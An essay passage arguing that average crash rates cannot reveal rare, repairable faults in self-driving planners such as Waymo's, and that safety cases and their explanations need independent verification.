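A dangerous fault can go unnoticed in a good average safety record. Suppose a planner mishandles a certain situation once every 5 million miles and injures someone in one of every 50 such cases. Over 200 million miles, roughly the total in the title of Waymo's 2026 post, it would fail 40 times and cause about one injury. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would have about 200 over that distance, and that number would vary by around 14 through chance alone, so one more or one fewer would not be noticeable.

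Near-miss measures would also overlook some faults. When the car in Austin passed the bus, the lane ahead may well have been clear, so its distance to the next vehicle could have looked normal. The manoeuvre was dangerous because a child might have stepped out. The fault came to light through a media report, a school district's complaints and cameras on buses, rather than through crash statistics or an explanation from inside the network.

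Once someone has noticed a fault, a crash rate doesn't help locate it. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into a crash with one injury. Investigators may want to know whether the car detected the child, when it began to brake and whether it could have braked sooner. Even if the fleet injures far fewer children than human drivers do, a repairable defect could still have caused this injury.

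Engineers can sometimes repair a fault without an explanation. They could collect a thousand recordings of stopped school buses, add a rule that keeps the car waiting, and test it on all of them. This is probably the fastest response to a known hazard, but it protects only against situations that resemble the recordings. Someone must also identify the hazard first, which is easier for a school bus than for a dark patch of asphalt.

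Software updates weaken the statistical case further, because most of the miles on record were driven on earlier versions. If each of the 3,067 recalled cars drove 150 miles a day, together they would cover the 10 million miles of the injury example in about three weeks. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles for US drivers. By the same calculation as for the buses, even a fleet with no deaths would need about 300 million miles to show a lower rate, which would take these cars 21 months. A company that updates its planner every few weeks would have to assume that each new version is no more deadly than the last, or support that claim with other evidence.

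A company would have to present that evidence in a safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The same risk applies to any explanation included in a safety case. If a company claims that its planner slows down near schools because it detects children, an independent assessor should be able to remove the children from recorded scenes, rerun the planner and check whether it still slows down.
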